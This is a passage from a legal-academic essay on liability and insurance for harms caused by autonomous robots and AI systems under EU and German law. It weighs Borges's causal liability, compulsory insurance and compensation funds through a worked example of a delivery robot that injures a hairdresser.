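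Wagner's objection is stronger where control is shared. Suppose that fifty firms each run a fleet of the same robot model, and that each fleet injures four people a year at a cost of €9,000 per injury. The injuries cost €1.8 million a year in total. The producer could halve their number with a software update that costs €100,000. If the producer has to pay for the injuries, it will write the update, which would save it €900,000 in injury costs. If the operators have to pay, each would save only €18,000, so none would commission the update alone.

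The producer might still write the update if its customers were parcel firms, which keep accident records, buy in bulk and could probably tell which model was safer. Private buyers would find this much harder, but they also tend to be the operators with the least control, so Borges's rule is more likely to make the producer liable in their case.

Operators could also try to recover what they had paid from the producer. The European Law Institute's *Public Consultation on Civil Liability* suggests that special rules for AI may matter more for such recourse than for the victim's own claim. It asks why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. Without a special rule, the parcel firm would generally have to show a contractual right or a defect to recover its money. A producer whose robots were safe enough not to count as defective would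 therefore keep its €100,000 and not write the update. Borges's criterion is a good answer to Wagner when one party clearly dominates, but the shared case also needs a rule on recourse, which his abstract does not contain.

Schwartz also objects that a producer held strictly liable for accidents, even when its cars were as safe as people could expect, would have no reason to aim for especially high safety, because it would have to pay anyway. This is mistaken, because the producer can still reduce how much it pays. In the example, the update would cut its bill in half. The incentive weakens under a rule based on defects, once the robots meet the required standard.

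Schwartz's argument about fairness is more persuasive. He argues that the keeper benefits from each journey and should therefore bear the ordinary risks of driving, while product liability should protect the public from product defects. A producer who sold a robot without defects years ago and has no say in where it goes could reasonably object to strict liability on the same grounds. But Borges would not make that producer strictly liable, because it no longer has the central role. The objection is much weaker for a producer who still steers the fleet and earns money every month from doing so.

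### Whom to sue

The hairdresser can see the parcel firm's logo on the robot, but not the contract that shows who chooses the routes and who can stop the fleet. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms considering EU liability directive* (2024) identifies this as a general problem, because so many firms take part in building an AI system that it is hard to determine which of them had control. Control can also move after the sale. *Embodied AI* (2025) raises the case of a new AI model running on existing hardware and asks whether the original manufacturer is then still at fault.

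If only the party with the central role is liable, the hairdresser has to guess which firm that is. She might sue the parcel firm and lose because the court finds that the producer was in control. If she sued both, she would risk paying the legal costs of the firm that was not liable, because in German courts the loser generally pays the winner's costs. She could also sue one firm and serve formal notice of the dispute on the other, which would stop her claim against the second firm from expiring in the meantime, but this is a lot of procedure for a €9,000 claim.

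Legislators could avoid the problem by naming the responsible party in advance. *Embodied AI* cites the Authorised Self-Driving Entity in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a model for designating who is responsible for a system's operation. Bertolini's single operator would serve the same purpose. Either is easier for victims than a control test that a court applies only after the accident.

Borges's rule can achieve nearly the same result if the operator always remains liable and the producer can be sued as well. The hairdresser could then sue the parcel firm without knowing anything about its contract with the producer. Control would still matter, but mainly to the two companies, which know far more about it than she does and can decide how to split the €9,000 after she is paid.

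## Insurance and compensation funds

A court judgment against the parcel firm would get the hairdresser little money if the firm is bankrupt. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, think strict liability for mobile autonomous systems "will probably not survive without adequate voluntary or mandatory insurance". They refer readers to three chapters of the volume they edited, including one by Borges.

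### Borges's 2019 chapter

Borges (2019) examines both insurance and compensation funds in *New Liability Concepts*, a chapter of *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. The chapter's headings, printed in the book's contents list, show that he discusses the purpose of compulsory insurance for operators and then for producers. He also considers funds for cases where insurance cover is lacking, and the disadvantages of funds that replace liability. He sees "potential" for funds in "the transformation process", presumably the years in which autonomous systems are still new.

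These headings show which questions Borges raises, but not whether he wants to require operators or producers to insure, for which systems, or who should pay into a fund. He probably sees funds as a supplement to liability, because he lists disadvantages of replacing it and was still advocating strict liability in 2022.

### Compulsory motor insurance

Liability is most commonly backed by insurance that the liable person takes out. German motor insurance is a good model because it already works alongside strict liability.

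A car's keeper must have insurance before driving on public roads, and the policy must also cover the car's owner and driver. The keeper must keep the car safe, though someone else may hold formal title to it, according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*. Under the same rule, a parcel firm that leased its robots from a bank would have to insure them.

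A cyclist injured by a car can claim from the keeper's insurer without suing the keeper first. The insurer generally has to pay her even if the keeper has broken the terms of the policy. It can then recover money from the keeper, though for many breaches, including drunk driving, only up to €5,000. If the driver flees or the car has no insurance, the cyclist can claim from Verkehrsopferhilfe, a compensation fund run by the motor insurers.

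Keepers pay for this through their premiums. Someone who no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers reduce this problem by charging more after an accident or by making the policyholder bear part of the loss.

The insurer can also try to recover its money from the producer if the car's technology caused the accident. Taylor Wessing's *Insurance law aspects of autonomously driven vehicles* reports that the German legislature, when it amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017, left the two sides' insurers to settle who finally bears the cost. Armbrüster, in *The Future of Motor Liability and Insurance for Automated and Autonomous Driving*, argues that compulsory motor insurance keeps automated driving from causing a fundamental shift from motor liability to product liability. This seems right for victims, who deal with the same insurer whether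 a person or a computer was driving. For producers, it depends on how often motor insurers recover the money from them. Without a defect, the insurers' claims will usually fail, unless legislators make the producer strictly liable and let insurers rely on that.

The duty to insure does not cover a delivery robot that moves at walking pace. If legislators extended the duty to such robots, the hairdresser could note the robot's number plate and claim her €9,000 from its insurer.

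### What a policy might cost

An insurer calculates the basic premium by multiplying the accident rate by the average loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the parcel firm's forty robots injure four people a year and that each injury costs €9,000. The rate is 0.1 injuries per robot per year, so the expected annual loss is €900 per robot. If the insurer adds 25 per cent for expenses and reserves, the premium is €1,125 per robot, or €45,000 a year for the fleet.

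Insurance could even improve safety where control is shared. In the earlier example of fifty fleets, no single parcel firm would have paid €100,000 for a software update that saved it €18,000 a year. An insurer that covered six of the fleets would save €108,000 in the first year. It could pay the producer to write the update, or charge more for robots without it. Rival insurers would also benefit without paying for the update, which weakens the incentive, but six fleets with one insurer are still more likely to get it than fifty firms acting alone.

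### Insurance that pays whoever is liable

Under the German model, the insurer pays because the keeper is liable. Britain chose a different arrangement for self-driving cars. Morgan's *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* explains that compensation for road accidents in England and Wales depends on negligence, and a self-driving car has no negligent driver. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim directly if such a car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect in the car.

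The policyholder pays the premium, and the insurer can recover what it pays out from anyone who is liable under the ordinary rules, such as the producer of a defective car. If nobody is liable, the insurer bears the loss and passes it on in its premiums. A policyholder's reason to take care then depends mostly on the premiums and the policy's terms. For example, the Act lets an insurer include a right to recover its payment from a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

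For the hairdresser, the British arrangement would work almost as well as Borges's causal liability combined with compulsory insurance. In both cases she would have to prove that the robot injured her, and a solvent company would pay. If her losses exceeded the policy limit, she could still claim the rest from the parcel firm under causal liability, but under the British arrangement she would need some other legal basis for suing it.

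In a presentation published by the European Law Institute, the insurance lawyer Hans-Peter Schwintowski proposes replacing liability for robots entirely with a compensation model that works like health insurance and does not distinguish between the person who caused the damage and the person who suffered it. He argues that this creates no new costs, since the public already bears the loss when whoever caused it goes bankrupt. That is true of past losses, but the model could change the number of future accidents. A parcel firm that pays the same contribution after ten injuries as after none has little financial reason to replace a robot's worn camera. Schwintowski expects the model to reduce costs by minimising risks, but that would require strict safety inspections or contributions that rise with the risk.

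### Funds financed by levies

A levy of, for example, €50 on every robot sold can finance a fund. Producers pay the levy and probably pass much of it on to their customers. If the fund replaces liability, a victim applies to the fund instead of suing and no longer has to find out which firm was in control.

The main drawback of a fund is that it weakens producers' incentive to take care. A producer that skips its tests pays the same €50 levy as its careful competitor, and both finance the compensation for the injuries that follow. Borges has a heading on this "communitisation of the risks", just before his heading on disadvantages. The fund could reclaim its money from careless producers, but it would have to prove that they were careless, so the legal dispute would only shift to the fund's claim against the producer. It could also charge more for dangerous models, and the levy would then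 resemble an insurance premium.

Borges also has a section on the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, in which the Parliament asked the Commission to consider limited liability for producers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance. Under such a rule, a badly injured victim could receive less than under ordinary liability, unless the fund or the insurer paid the rest.

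A fund that only fills gaps, such as Verkehrsopferhilfe, does much less harm to incentives because the liable person still has to pay if they can. Collective cover may also be justified where nobody clearly controls the risk. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, suggests that social insurance might provide cover there, since liability cannot encourage someone to control a risk if the law cannot identify who is able to do so. Borges's rule for producers has the same limitation. If the systems of ten firms interact and none has the central role, the control criterion does not help a court choose between them.

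Brookings' *Navigating the future* proposes a victim compensation fund for autonomous vehicles in the United States, because uncertainty about liability may lead insurers to refuse cover and may deter smaller producers. This argument is strongest in the early years, before insurers have much experience with the vehicles.

### The Expert Group and the Parliament

The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies considered compulsory liability insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less likely the operator was to be able to pay. It did not recommend compulsory insurance for every operator. It wanted funds to compensate victims who had a valid claim but could not collect on it. Both instruments would thus support liability, which is also the most likely reading of Borges's headings.

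The European Parliament's draft of October 2020 was stricter. It would have required every frontend operator of a high-risk system to take out liability insurance, and backend operators to have business or product liability cover. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and personal injury and at €1 million for property damage and certain immaterial harm. Such caps make a risk easier to insure because they limit the insurer's losses. The Parliament generally rejected publicly financed funds to fill gaps in insurance, but it accepted a temporary fund for exceptional damage from systems that were not yet on the high-risk list.

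### Objections to compulsory cover

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, warns in its *Annual Report 2021–2022* (2022) that inappropriate compulsory insurance schemes can do more harm than good. The German insurers' association (GDV) is similarly cautious about liability reform. GDV's *The digital economy requires technology-specific amendments of the current legal framework* describes the European product liability regime, as it stood before its recent reform, as adequate for the digital economy. Compulsory insurance would bring insurers customers, but they have good reason to be wary of it, because it often requires them to pay victims even when the customer has broken the policy's terms. GDV's view of product liability does not show that strict liability for operators is uninsurable, since German insurers have covered the strict liability of car keepers for decades.

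Law-and-economics scholars worry that insurers have too little data on AI accidents. If the accident rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the basic premium could range from €450 to €1,800, and a cautious insurer would charge a price near the top of that range. Borges's causal liability would not solve this problem. Insurers would still have to estimate how many people the robots will injure, but they would no longer have to estimate how often a court will find the operator careless, as they must under a fault rule. They would have more claims to pay, but the claims would be easier to predict.

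This advantage would shrink if the producer replaced the operator as defendant whenever the producer had the central role, because neither firm's insurer could then be sure in advance which firm would have to pay. Insurers therefore have the same reason as victims to prefer a rule that always keeps the operator liable.

Insurance also works best when accidents are independent, and ERGO (2026) points out that a faulty update can affect many autonomous units at once. The fifty fleets in the example injure two hundred people in a normal year, but a faulty update could injure that many in one morning. Causal liability makes this worse for insurers, who would have to pay even if nobody could have foreseen the error. Under a fault rule, many of those losses would stay with the victims. A cap on the total payout for one event would make the risk easier to insure, but some victims would not be fully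 compensated.

Another objection is that AI systems differ too much for a general duty to insure. The economic case for compulsory insurance depends on the risk that the liable person cannot pay. A start-up with €50,000 in assets can lose no more than that to a €500,000 claim, so it may buy too little insurance and take too little care. A large carmaker can pay such a claim itself, even if its cars count as high-risk. The Expert Group's test included ability to pay, while the Parliament's high-risk list did not. The objection is sound against the Parliament's draft, but it does not apply to causal liability itself, because legislators can make every operator strictly liable and require insurance only from those whose machines could cause more damage than they can pay for.

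If insurance is compulsory and no insurer offers it, nobody can lawfully use the machine. Insurers would then in effect decide which AI systems may operate. German law largely avoids this problem for cars by requiring motor insurers to accept most applicants for the minimum cover, but that rule would be hard to copy for a new machine whose risks nobody can price. A better solution is to accept other forms of security. German drug producers, for example, are strictly liable for certain injuries from their medicines and must be able to show that they can pay, but may use a bank guarantee instead of insurance.

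### Cover and duties in 2026

Neither EU nor German law imposes a general duty on operators of AI systems to carry insurance. The contents list of *Liability for AI* (2023), the volume from a later Münster colloquium, describes the Commission's proposal for an AI liability directive as deferring an insurance duty and its product liability proposal as avoiding the issue. The Commission's withdrawal of the AI liability proposal also ended the planned review of insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) observes that scholars have paid comparatively little attention to what should happen after AI causes harm, including how to compensate victims.

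The new Product Liability Directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who cannot recover damages from any firm. But the provision covers only damage from defective products, so it would not help the hairdresser.

The duty to insure therefore depends on the type of machine. If the parcel firm used drones instead of pavement robots, German aviation law would make it strictly liable as their keeper and require it to have insurance.

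For most other systems, cover is voluntary. Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026) warns that AI could make product liability claims more complex and more expensive to defend. The insurance broker WTW sees gaps in existing cover. Its *AI liability in practice* (2026), based on a recording from summer 2025, adds that prominent court cases are influencing how insurers assess risks and design policies. Even a generous liability policy would not help the hairdresser under present law, because the insurer pays only if the parcel firm is liable, and the firm is not liable if it was careful, as it was here.
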